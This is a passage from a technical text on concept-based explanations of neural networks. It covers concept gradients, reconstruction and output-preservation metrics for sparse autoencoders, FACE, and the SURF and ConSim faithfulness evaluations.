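The methods so far assume that each concept has one direction, the same for every input. In *Concept Gradient*, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) argue that this is generally false. If the true boundary between activations with and without the concept is curved, the flat boundary that defines a CAV describes the concept poorly, and a gradient taken along the CAV is inaccurate.

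The concept gradient method replaces the linear classifier with any differentiable function c(a) that predicts the concept from the activation. In practice, c is usually a copy of the network trained further to predict the concept. However, c only turns activations into concept values, and no decoder turns them back into activations, so there is no path from the concept to the output.

Their solution is to connect the two through the activation, which both c and g take as input. If the activation were a single number, the chain rule would give dy/dc = (dy/da) / (dc/da). With many coordinates, division by a vector is impossible, and they use the pseudo-inverse, the closest available substitute. With the letters adapted, the formula for one concept is

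CG(a) = ∇c(a) · ∇g(a) / ‖∇c(a)‖²

This formula has the same form as the decoder version, but ∇c(a)/‖∇c(a)‖² replaces the fixed direction Dₖ and can point in a different direction for each input. This vector is the smallest change in the activation that raises the concept by one unit. The formula also uses the true activation, since nothing needs reconstructing.

Choosing the "smallest" change is an assumption, because infinitely many changes raise a concept by one unit. The published version of *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one coordinate stands for colour, the other stands for shape, and the output is colour minus shape. Changing only the colour gives a score of 1 for the concept "colour". If each unit of colour also added α units of shape, the score would be 1 − α. The paper uses the change that leaves shape alone, which is the natural reading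 of "the effect of colour", although in real images the two may never vary separately.

If c is linear, with c(a) = v · a, the formula reduces to v · ∇g(a)/‖v‖². The usual CAV score, v · ∇g(a)/‖v‖, has the same sign and differs only by a factor of ‖v‖. This scale can matter. In another example from Bai and colleagues, the output is 0.1x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are x₀ and x₁, so the true gradients are 0.1 and 1. A hidden layer stores x₀ at a hundredth of its size. At that layer, the CAV scores are 10 and 1, which reverses the order, while the new formula gives the correct 0.1 and 1. In trained image networks, though, they found that the choice of scaling made almost no difference.

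#### Evidence for the nonlinear version

To test the nonlinear method against known answers, Bai and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial task. The two concepts are sine functions of the two inputs, and the output is 0.3633 times the first concept plus 0.2271 times the second, so these coefficients are the true concept gradients for every input. The mean squared error was 0.035 for CAV scores at the best of three layers and 0.0036 for the nonlinear method. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.19 for CAVs, which is nearly as large as the smaller true gradient, and 0.06 for the nonlinear method. Part of the gap may come from scale rather than curvature, because the CAV score is divided by ‖v‖ and so isn't in the same units as the true gradient.

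Concept gradients were also tested on classifiers for 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as bill shape as the concepts. In the published figures, the 30 attributes that concept gradients scored highest for each image included more of those that human annotators had marked as relevant than the top 30 from CAVs did (0.64 against 0.53 on the VGG16 network, and 0.61 against 0.56 on Inception v3). But the annotators didn't know what the network uses. A classifier might recognise an albatross by the sea behind it, and a faithful method would then do badly on this test. The result is therefore evidence of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, rather than of faithfulness.

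The same experiments show how much the score depends on the concept model. For one Inception v3 classifier and a fixed set of concepts, with gradients taken at the input image, the match with human labels was 0.87 when the concept model was also an Inception v3, 0.54 when it was a ResNet50, and 0.49 when it was a VGG16. Bai and colleagues explain that an activation often contains the same information in several places, and a concept model may use a different place than the network does. The two gradients then don't align, and the score understates the concept's importance. A low score can therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the concept or that the two models get it from different parts of the activation.

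One recommendation is to start the concept model from the network's own weights, which reduces its mismatch with the network. But a near-copy of the network may have similar gradients for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Even the sign of a concept's score can change with the concept model. Bai and colleagues use complications as concepts to explain a network that predicts death after a heart attack. Chronic heart failure scores +3.27 with the nonlinear concept model and −1.26 with the linear one. The positive score agrees with the medical literature, but that literature is about patients, so the agreement doesn't establish what this network learned.

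#### One concept at a time or all together

An analyst working with several concepts has to decide what happens to the others when one changes. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with the output x₀ + x₁ and two overlapping concepts, c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. The concepts matter about equally when scored separately, with gradients of 1 and 1.09 (the paper reports 1.01 for the second, but the formula gives 1.1/1.01). When they are scored jointly, the gradients are −9 and 10.

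The joint scores correctly give the effect of changing one concept while holding the other fixed, which the separate scores don't measure. Raising c₀ by 1 while holding c₁ fixed requires x₁ to fall by 10, so the output changes by 1 − 10 = −9. On the bird images, joint scores matched the human labels much less well than separate ones (0.35 against 0.61 for Inception v3), and Bai and colleagues score concepts separately in practice.

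The decoder-based gradient is a joint score, since it measures the effect of changing one concept activation while holding the rest fixed. This explains what went wrong with dictionary B. The formula of Bai and colleagues, applied to each concept separately, gives B2 a gradient of 0 because B2's activation depends only on a₂, and the output doesn't depend on a₂. Scoring B1 and B2 jointly gives them gradients of 2 and 1.2, the same as through the decoder.

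Separate scoring also has a drawback. B1 now gets a gradient of 1.28 which, multiplied by its activation of 0.4, gives a score of 0.51. The two scores no longer add up to the output of 2, so an analyst can't read them as each concept's share of the output.

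## Does the concept model preserve the network's output?

Concept gradients computed at the reconstruction â describe how g arrives at g(â). They describe the network only to the extent that g(â) matches its actual output, g(a). The first test after fitting is therefore to run the network on texts not used in the fit, replace each activation at the split point with its reconstruction, run g on the result, and compare the output with the original. Interpreto's built-in metrics compare only the activations with their reconstructions, which takes less computation because it doesn't involve g.

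### Comparing activations

The mean squared error is the average of ‖a − â‖² over a set of activations. Because this error depends on their scale, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance as its main measure:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖a − â‖² / Σ‖a − ā‖²

where ā is the average activation. A concept model that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The aircraft SAE scored 0.9978 on test images. A high value can still hide a serious loss, because the directions with the most variance dominate both sums. In GPT-2, where Delisle and Tan found a single direction with 97% of the variance, a concept model that reproduced only that direction would score 0.97.

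Interpreto's two metrics have misleading names. According to Interpreto's *Reconstruction Metrics*, "MSE" adds up the distances ‖a − â‖ without squaring or averaging them, so it grows with the number of activations. "FID" stands for Fréchet inception distance, which normally compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of two sets of vectors. The documentation of simet, another Python library, gives the usual formula (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries):

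‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

Interpreto's code computes a 1-Wasserstein distance instead, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to form the other. Either version can show whether the reconstructions as a group resemble the activations that g normally receives, but not whether each reconstruction belongs to the right text. A concept model that swapped the activations of two texts would get a perfect distance of 0, even though g would give each text the other's output.

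### How a small error can change the output

Let r = a − â be the reconstruction error, as before. To first order, the change in the output is

g(a) − g(â) ≈ r · ∇g(a)

so only the part of the error that lies along the gradient matters. Suppose the error has length 0.1 and the gradient of a logit has length 50. If the two point the same way, the reconstruction lowers the logit by 5, which in a choice between two classes can turn a probability of 99.3% into 50%. If they are perpendicular, the logit stays where it was. The squared error is 0.01 in both cases.

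An error in a random direction would usually be closer to the harmless case. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.036, so the logit would move by roughly 0.2. But a concept model's errors aren't random, because fitting the model leaves out whatever would reduce the reconstruction loss least, and that loss doesn't depend on g. If a network marks negated sentences with a small shift in a direction to which g is very sensitive, a concept model can drop the shift with almost no increase in reconstruction loss.

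### Comparing outputs

For a classifier, the usual comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original class probabilities p and the probabilities q that g computes from the reconstruction:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence between the network's original class probabilities and those it gives with the concept model's reconstruction is 0 when the two agree. If the reconstruction changes the probabilities of two classes from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23 nats, even though the predicted class is the same.

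The KL divergence can miss large changes in the logits when the network is confident. If the difference between a classifier's two logits falls from 10 to 5, the top class's probability stays above 99%, and the divergence is only about 0.006. When importance scores explain logits, as Interpreto's do for classifiers, the analyst should therefore compare the logits too.

For language models, a common measure is the loss recovered. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the token that actually comes next. Let L be the average loss of the original network, L̂ the loss with reconstructed activations, and L₀ the loss with every activation at the split point set to zero. Then

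loss recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

Setting a whole layer to zero usually ruins the network, so a concept model can score high on this scale even if it changes the output substantially. With L = 3, L₀ = 10 and L̂ = 3.35, the concept model recovers 95% of the loss, but the probability of the correct token falls by about 30% on a typical token. The loss also measures how well the network predicts the text, so it can miss changes in the network's output. If the reconstruction turns some right predictions into wrong ones and some wrong ones into right ones, their effects on the loss can cancel. The KL divergence between the original and new outputs counts both kinds of change.

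All these averages can hide cases where the concept model fails completely. The research post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* computes a ratio of the same form for each prompt. It measures how well about 1,000 SAE concepts and error terms preserve the language model Gemma-2 2B's preference for the correct verb form when everything else is held at its average. The average ratio was 0.83, but prompts on which the model had no clear preference had a denominator near zero and produced extreme values. On the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts where the model was confident, the average was 0.53, but the selected components worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

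Interpreto's *Concept Explanation Metrics* says users can measure reconstruction error in the activations or in the logits. The code lists both options, but choosing the logits raises a `NotImplementedError`. For now, users have to pass the decoded activations through g and compare the outputs themselves.

### Fitting concepts to the output as well

If reconstruction error is a poor guide to the output, one remedy is to include the output in the fit. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, do this for non-negative matrix factorisation. They argue that ordinary factorisation favours directions with high variance, which need not be the ones that separate the classes. Their method chooses the concept activations Z and the dictionary D to minimise

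½‖A − ZDᵀ‖² + λ KL(g(A) ‖ g(ZDᵀ))

where A holds the activations, λ sets the weight of the new penalty, and the divergence compares the probabilities computed from the logits. A result called Pinsker's inequality then limits how far the predictions can drift: the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most √(2 KL). This bound depends on the divergence that the fit achieves, so it promises nothing in advance.

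Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with two earlier methods based on the same factorisation, ICE and CRAFT, using 25 concepts each. They tested two image classifiers on thousands of images the classifiers had labelled correctly, so any mistake after the replacement comes from the reconstruction.

| Classifier and images | ICE: error | ICE: KL | CRAFT: error | CRAFT: KL | FACE: error | FACE: KL |
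|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.497 | 0.220 |
| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.462 | 0.458 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.375 | 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.117 | 0.469 | 0.191 | 0.400 | 0.180 | 0.221 |
| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.111 | 0.631 | 0.192 | 0.793 | 0.166 | 0.296 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.135 | 0.121 | 0.247 | 0.160 | 0.156 | 0.022 |

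ICE has the lowest mean squared error in every row, and FACE has the lowest divergence. Comparing ICE with CRAFT is more informative, because neither method uses the network's output. ICE reconstructs the activations better than CRAFT in all six rows, but in three of them its predictions are further from the network's. For the trains class, only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions kept the correct label in ResNet-34, while FACE's kept it for every image in every class.

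The improvement varies a lot. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, it is only 0.02, and the remaining divergence of 0.22 is about as large as in the example of a prediction that drops from 90% to 60%. FACE also did better when Bhusal and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell. With ResNet-34 on ImageNet, FACE scored 0.891, against 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE. On CelebA, its lead over CRAFT (0.635 against 0.604) was no larger than the variation between CRAFT's runs.

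The penalty weight λ needs tuning for each dataset. Even a very small weight helped, but on ImageNet and COCO, weights of 1,000 or more made the removal results much worse. On CelebA, which has only four classes, weights up to about 100,000 did not have this effect. Bhusal and colleagues have tested the method only on convolutional image networks, and they have not studied whether people find the new concepts harder to understand.

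Once the divergence is part of the fit, it is no longer an independent check. The method adjusts each image's concept activations as well as the dictionary, so those activations can partly encode the network's prediction for that image. A fairer test would keep the dictionary fixed, compute concept activations for new images from the network's activations alone, and then compare the predictions.

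A low divergence also provides little evidence about whether individual scores are correct. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head and FACE's was the fur. Bhusal and colleagues present the fur as closer to what the classifier uses. FACE's better match to the classifier's predictions supports its dictionary as a whole, but doesn't establish that fur should rank first.

### Scoring the reconstruction error

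The other remedy, the error term of Marks and colleagues, leaves the fit as it is and adds r back to the reconstruction. With zero as the baseline, the score of r is r · ∇g(a), which is the first-order estimate of how much the output changes when the concept model drops r. In the earlier example with an error of length 0.1, the error term would get a score of 5. Adding up all the scores gives

Σ zₖ(Dₖ · ∇g(a)) + r · ∇g(a) = (a − d) · ∇g(a)

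so the total no longer depends on how well the concept model reconstructs the activation. A poor reconstruction only moves credit from the named concepts to the error term.

If the program did not hold r fixed, raising a concept activation would raise the reconstruction and lower r by the same amount, so every concept gradient would be zero.

Adding r back also makes the output test pass automatically. Dz + d + r equals a for any concept model, even an untrained one, so g returns the original output exactly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, warn that the corrected model may match the network's output without using the same mechanisms. The important quantity is how much of the output depends on the error terms.

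In recent measurements, that share is often large. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer language model, the components that process each token separately, with a concept model of 10 million concepts. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. Without error terms, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts, partly because errors build up from layer to layer. They chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, which makes the test harder. With error terms added, 39% of the paths from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through at least one error term, and the rest ran only through concepts. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each error term on the logits, so users can check this for their own prompts.

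*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 concepts per layer. On prompts for tasks such as addition and multiple-choice questions, the SAEs' error terms accounted for 6% of the variance after the first layer and 53% at layer 22. But a large share of the variance doesn't necessarily mean an equally large effect on the output. When Li and Subramani kept every error term and removed the concepts that mattered most for addition, the model could no longer add at all, so the error terms alone were not enough for the task.

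The concepts alone don't always preserve the network's output. Marks and colleagues found that Pythia-70M lost much of its ability to choose the right verb form when they removed the reconstruction errors in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. Removing the errors in what individual layers add did less damage. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B.

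The damage may occur because the error contains information that the SAE missed, or only because the error keeps the activation within the range that later layers can handle. In the second case, removing the error would disrupt the network without losing any specific information. The experiments on Gemma-2 2B favour the first explanation. When the researchers replaced an error term with the one from a prompt that called for the other verb form, the model shifted towards that form, so the error must carry something specific to the prompt. A commenter on the post pointed out that both explanations could be partly true.

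Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid reconstruction error by using the network's own neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. But people in a survey by Marks and colleagues rated neurons as significantly harder to interpret than SAE concepts.

### Why a good reconstruction isn't enough

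Scores computed from a poor reconstruction are less trustworthy because they explain an output that the network didn't produce. However, a good reconstruction is not enough to validate the scores. For example, a concept model that copies the activation, with one "concept" per coordinate, has no error, no divergence and a loss recovered of 100%, but it has found no concepts. Even a dictionary of random directions can reconstruct activations well.

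Delisle and Tan prove a stronger result for activations that all lie along a single direction. If an SAE has at least four concepts and can use two at once, infinitely many versions of it reconstruct these activations perfectly. The active directions in one such SAE can even be almost perpendicular to those in another.

Their proof uses pairs of cancelling directions like those described earlier, which here tilt away from v towards u and −u, where u is perpendicular to v. Suppose each direction is 80 degrees from v, the activation is v, and the gradient of g is 1 along v and 1 along u. The two concepts then get scores of about 3.3 and −2.3, while a dictionary containing v itself would give a single score of 1. Both dictionaries reproduce the activation and the output exactly, but the pair's scores come mostly from u, a direction in which the network's activations never vary.

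## Do the importance scores account for the output?

Comparing g(â) with g(a) tests the encoder and the dictionary but not the importance scores, which could be replaced with random numbers without changing the reconstruction. Testing the scores requires a surrogate, a function meant to reproduce the network's output from the explanation alone. The smaller the gap between the surrogate's output and the network's, the more of the output the explanation accounts for.

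### Two evaluations that leave the scores out

Two older discovery methods came with surrogates of their own. ICE, the method of Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, fits a non-negative matrix factorisation to images of one class. Its surrogate decodes the concept activations and runs the rest of the network on the result, so ŷ = g(â). Zhang and colleagues then compute two numbers over n images:

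agreement = (number of images on which y and ŷ have the same top class) / n

relative error = Σ|yₜ − ŷₜ| / Σ|yₜ|

where yₜ is the logit of the image's true class.

ConceptSHAP, the method of Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, comes with a measure of how accurate the classifier can still be when it receives only the concept activations z:

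completeness = (best accuracy of g(m(z)) − chance) / (accuracy of g(a) − chance)

Here m maps concept activations back to an activation, and "best" means the best over all such mappings. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network with 500 hidden units to serve as m. A completeness of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they preserve the classifier's full accuracy. Accuracy here is agreement with the true labels, not with the classifier's outputs.

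Neither formula contains an importance score, so wrong scores can't lower the result. How much this matters depends on where the scores come from. At the last layer, ICE's score for concept k is the concept gradient, Dₖ · w, where w is the weight vector of the class. Multiplying each concept's score by its activation and summing over concepts gives the reconstructed logit, apart from a constant. ICE's evaluation therefore covers its own scores, as long as the program computes them correctly. It doesn't cover scores that another rule assigns to the same dictionary.

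ConceptSHAP scores concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. A concept's score is the gain in completeness from adding it, averaged over all the orders in which the concepts could be added. Completeness itself is calculated without the scores, so shuffling them among the concepts would leave it unchanged.

### SURF's surrogate and error measures

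Kumar and Ahuja designed their measure, SURF (short for "surrogate faithfulness"), to close this gap. They set three requirements for a surrogate test. First, the surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the mental arithmetic a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that step needs a neural network, the explanation has only moved the difficulty there. Second, the surrogate should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores. Third, the error should cover all of the network's outputs, not just the predicted class.

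Their surrogate copies the form of a classifier's final layer, which computes the logit of class i as wᵢ · a + bᵢ. Dividing the weight vector by its length and multiplying by it again changes nothing:

yᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ × (wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖ · a) + bᵢ

Written this way, the layer already looks like a concept explanation. Each class has one concept, with the direction wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖ and the importance ‖wᵢ‖. SURF puts the explanation's own concepts and scores in their place:

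ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ zᵢₖ + bᵢ

where αᵢₖ is the importance of concept k for class i and zᵢₖ is its concept activation. (The concept activations carry a class index because many methods fit separate concepts for each class.) The surrogate has nothing to train and doesn't use the decoder. With five concepts, a patient reader could work out a logit on paper.

SURF has two error measures, averaged over n inputs and, for the logits, C classes:

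logit error = (1/nC) Σₓ Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

probability error = (1/2n) Σₓ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

The probability error, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two predictions equal. Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because each has a weakness that the other lacks. Logits have no fixed scale, so a logit error of 2 may be small for one network and large for another. Averaging over 101 classes also dilutes an error in the class that matters most. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but the predicted class dominates them, so large logit errors in other classes may hardly show.

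### A check with known answers

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the three evaluations on explanations they had built themselves. The network was a ResNet-50 trained to sort photographs into the 101 object classes of Caltech-101. The perfect explanation was the final layer, rewritten as above. In a partly random version, they kept the directions and drew each importance score at random between 0 and 1. In a fully random version, they drew the directions at random too. A sound evaluation should give the perfect explanation no error, the partly random one some error, and the fully random one the most. The table gives averages over ten runs, and the ConceptSHAP column uses a mapping trained with cross-entropy loss, as in the original method.

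| Explanation | ICE evaluation: same top class | ConceptSHAP evaluation: same top class | SURF: same top class | SURF: logit error | SURF: probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Random scores | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| Random scores and directions | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |

The first two rows are identical for ICE and ConceptSHAP because their formulas don't use importance scores. Only SURF's value changes when the scores are random.

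ConceptSHAP also ranks the explanations in the wrong order, with 9% agreement for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the fully random one. A mapping that reproduces every logit from the perfect explanation almost certainly exists, so the 9% is due to training, which didn't find it, rather than to the definition of completeness. If the 101 weight vectors are linearly independent, some vector u satisfies wᵢ · u = ‖wᵢ‖ for every class, and m(z) = zu is such a mapping. The random explanation's result also depends on training. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the mapping to minimise the logit error instead, agreement fell from 97.6% to 6.1%. The evaluation thus measures how well m was trained as much as it measures the concepts. The setting was also unusual for ConceptSHAP, whose mapping normally receives all concepts at once but here received a single number per class.

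SURF was certain to pass the first row because the perfect explanation is the final layer written in SURF's own form. The check shows that SURF responds to bad scores, a minimal requirement that the other two evaluations don't meet, but it can't show that SURF ranks imperfect explanations correctly. Randomising the directions as well as the scores raises the probability error only from 0.862 to 0.883, so this measure is already near its practical maximum when only the scores are random.

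### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. Three of these methods have not been described yet. CDISCO uses a singular value decomposition (SVD, a close relative of PCA). MCD treats a concept as a whole subspace rather than one direction, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that finds its concepts in segments of images. The last column is the rank correlation between the surrogate's ordering of the classes and the network's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

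| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

Even the best method, the SAE, puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP do no better on this measure than the fully random explanation. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful, but SURF has no threshold for faithfulness, and the differences between the methods are large.

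ICE shows how an explanation can agree with the network on the top class 98.9% of the time and still have a probability error of 0.628. Suppose the network gives the right class a logit of 8 and the other 100 classes a logit of 0 each, which makes the right class 97% likely. If the surrogate gives the right class 8 and the others 4 each, the right class still ranks first by a wide margin, but its probability drops to 35%, a probability error of 0.61.

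We would expect such errors from ICE because it fits each class's concepts only to images of that class. When the input is a photograph of a dolphin, the surrogate computes the dolphin logit from dolphin concepts, but it computes the other 100 logits from concepts for pianos, pagodas and so on, which were never fitted to anything like a dolphin. Kumar and Ahuja name this mismatch as one of two main causes. The other is that most methods have no built-in constraint that makes the scores add up to the logit. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD do have one, but it holds only if a residual is included, and the residual can't be presented as a concept because it is uninterpretable.

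The SAE avoids the problem with foreign images because all classes share its concepts. It had 505 concepts, the same total as five for each of 101 classes, and any five could be active for a given image. This makes the comparison somewhat uneven, but the unevenness reflects a real difference between the methods. Someone who only wants to know why the network recognised a dolphin may not care about the piano logit, and the error on that one class would then be the fairer measure.

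The SAE also led on three of the four other networks. The exception was a network that predicts facial attributes such as glasses or a beard, where MCD had a lower logit error than the SAE (2.83 against 3.16) and got more of the attributes right (96.6% against 81.9%). The SAE's errors varied between networks. In the appendix, Kumar and Ahuja report a probability error of 0.226 on an InceptionV3 network and 0.567 on a VGG11. On the VGG11, the SAE's surrogate matched the network's top class for only 62% of images, against 94% for ICE, despite a far lower logit error (0.47 against 3.58). On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the SAE's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average, against 32.6 years for CDISCO. The network's own estimates miss the true age by 5.14 years on average.

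Using more concepts didn't always help. As Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both soon levelled off. CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP barely improved or got worse on at least one measure. SURF can therefore help an analyst decide how many concepts to use, which earlier work had mostly set by habit.

### Scores that were never weights

SURF multiplies each importance score by a concept activation and uses the product as a contribution to a logit. This suits concept gradients but not scores in other units, and two of the worst results in the benchmark come from methods with such scores.

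Each ConceptSHAP score is a concept's share of an accuracy measure called completeness. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which the output is 1 if an odd number of concepts is present and 0 otherwise. If any one concept is left out, the output is impossible to predict and completeness is 0. With all of them, completeness is 1. By symmetry, every concept gets the same positive score, which sensibly describes its importance. These scores would be useless as weights in a sum, because the output doesn't rise with the number of concepts present. A linear final layer can't compute such a function, but the example shows that the scores measure how much each concept helps predict the output, not how much it adds to it.

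CRAFT's scores come from a sensitivity analysis that measures how much of the variation in the output is due to each concept. The scores don't show direction, since a concept that lowers the logit varies it as much as one that raises it. CRAFT's concept activations also can't be negative, so in SURF's surrogate its concepts can push a logit up but hardly ever down. This may explain why, on the network that predicts facial attributes, CRAFT's surrogate was right about only 19.6% of the attributes, much worse than tossing a coin. Most faces lack most attributes, so a surrogate that predicted "present" nearly every time would have a similarly low accuracy.

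The objection has limits. If the scores were all too small by the same factor, the classes would keep their order, apart from the effect of the constants bᵢ. The rank correlations of 0.068 for CRAFT and 0.005 for ConceptSHAP indicate that the order changes. The scores could still be in different units for each class, which an analyst could test by fitting one scale factor per class on separate images before measuring the error. A practical reply to the objection is that readers will take a bar chart of importance scores as contributions, whatever the method's designers intended, and SURF measures how wrong they would be.

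### What a low error leaves open

For concept gradients, SURF's surrogate test repeats the comparison of g(â) with g(a) if all classes share one dictionary. The surrogate's sum is then the logit of the reconstruction, apart from a constant, as it was for ICE's own scores. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues prove this in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) for gradient times activation and for two other rules, which score a concept by adding it to an empty explanation or by removing it from the full one. When the decoder and the final layer are both linear, all three rules give identical scores, which add up exactly to the reconstructed logit. The team confirmed this up to rounding error on a ResNet-50, with PCA, NMF, K-means and an SAE as concept models.

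A low SURF error therefore doesn't show which dictionary is right. In the earlier example, where the network's output is 2a₁, dictionaries A and B both have an error of zero, even though B's most important concept would be named after a coordinate that doesn't affect the output. SURF is most useful for checking scores from some other rule and for catching mistakes in the code that computes them.

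SURF is also restricted to the final layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. There, h has already done nearly all of the network's work, and a good result says little about how the network arrived at the concepts. Kůr and colleagues define a related quantity, the attribution error, that applies at any split point. It is the typical difference (a root mean square) between the network's output and the sum of the scores for that input:

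f(x) ≈ b + Σₖ sₖ(x)

where b is the output that the decoder and g produce when every concept activation is zero. They prove that this error is at most the sum of two others. One is the error from replacing activations with their reconstructions. The other, the additivity error, is the gap between the scores' total and the output for the reconstruction.

At earlier layers, the additivity error can be large even if the reconstruction is perfect. In the earlier saturation example, gradient times activation gives a score of 0, while removing the concept gives the right score. But if the output is min(1, z₁ + z₂) and both concepts are at 1, removing either one changes nothing, so the removal scores also add up to 0 even though the output is 1. Kůr and colleagues derive an upper limit on the additivity error from how sharply the output curves. In their test with a nonlinear decoder, the resulting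 limit on the attribution error was 100 to 1,000 or more times the actual error, so an analyst should measure the error rather than rely on the limit.

Because the scores can differ freely from input to input, a rule that always assigned the entire output to concept 1, and nothing to the others, would have zero attribution error. SURF's surrogate avoids this problem by using the same weights for every input. Giving concept 1 all the weight would predict the logit well only if the logit rose and fell with concept 1.

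### Letting a language model be the reader

SURF's surrogate does arithmetic on the concept activations and doesn't use the concepts' labels, so an explanation with absurd labels, or none, gets the same result. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests the labels, scores and concepts together by measuring whether an explanation helps a reader predict the classifier's output. Researchers call this property simulatability and have usually measured it with human volunteers. ConSim uses a language model as the reader, or simulator, which made it possible to run 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

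Each experiment has three phases. The simulator first gets a description of the task, such as guessing a person's occupation from a short biography, and in some versions a list of the concepts that matter most for each class. It then sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, with or without the concepts behind each one. Finally, it has to predict the classifier's output for 20 new texts. It gets no explanation for these, since an explanation would give the answer away. The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's:

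simulatability = (number of texts on which the simulator's answer equals f(x)) / (number of texts)

The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that ignored it and solved the task perfectly would score about 50%.

The importance scores are gradient times activation at the penultimate layer. Poché and colleagues rescale them so that their absolute values sum to 1, drop those below 0.05, and give the simulator each remaining score as one of four symbols, from "--" to "++". Each concept appears as the five words that activate it most, plus the five that activate it least if it can be negative.

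Scores from different datasets or classifiers aren't comparable, so Poché and colleagues treated each setting as a vote and ranked the methods by how many others they beat. NMF came first, and SAEs and independent component analysis tied for second. Treating each neuron as a concept came fourth and giving no explanation fifth. PCA and SVD came last, so their explanations were worse than none. NMF also came first in a smaller set of experiments with two versions of Gemini 1.5.

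SVD's last place is the clearest sign that usefulness and faithfulness differ. For a given number of concepts, no linear method reconstructs activations with a smaller squared error, and Poché and colleagues note that SVD beat other methods on several of the usual metrics. With a linear final layer, its scores also add up to the reconstructed logit. But SVD packs information from all the texts into as few directions as possible, and the resulting word lists were of little use to the simulator. Across methods, simulatability tended to rise with faithfulness metrics and fall with explanation complexity, as expected if the simulator needs explanations that are both accurate and easy to understand.

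### Simulators that don't need the explanation

In ConSim, explanations made no detectable difference when the prompt contained real class names. They helped only after Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the simulator could no longer answer by doing the task itself.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed this up with newer simulators and more datasets in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. The ranking was broadly the same. SAEs, independent component analysis and a variant of NMF scored above the no-explanation baseline, while PCA and SVD were near the bottom. But on several datasets, a simulator that had seen only the task description and the class names scored above 70%. Labelling every text correctly would score only 50%, so the simulator must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about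 the classifier, presumably because some texts are misleading for any model.

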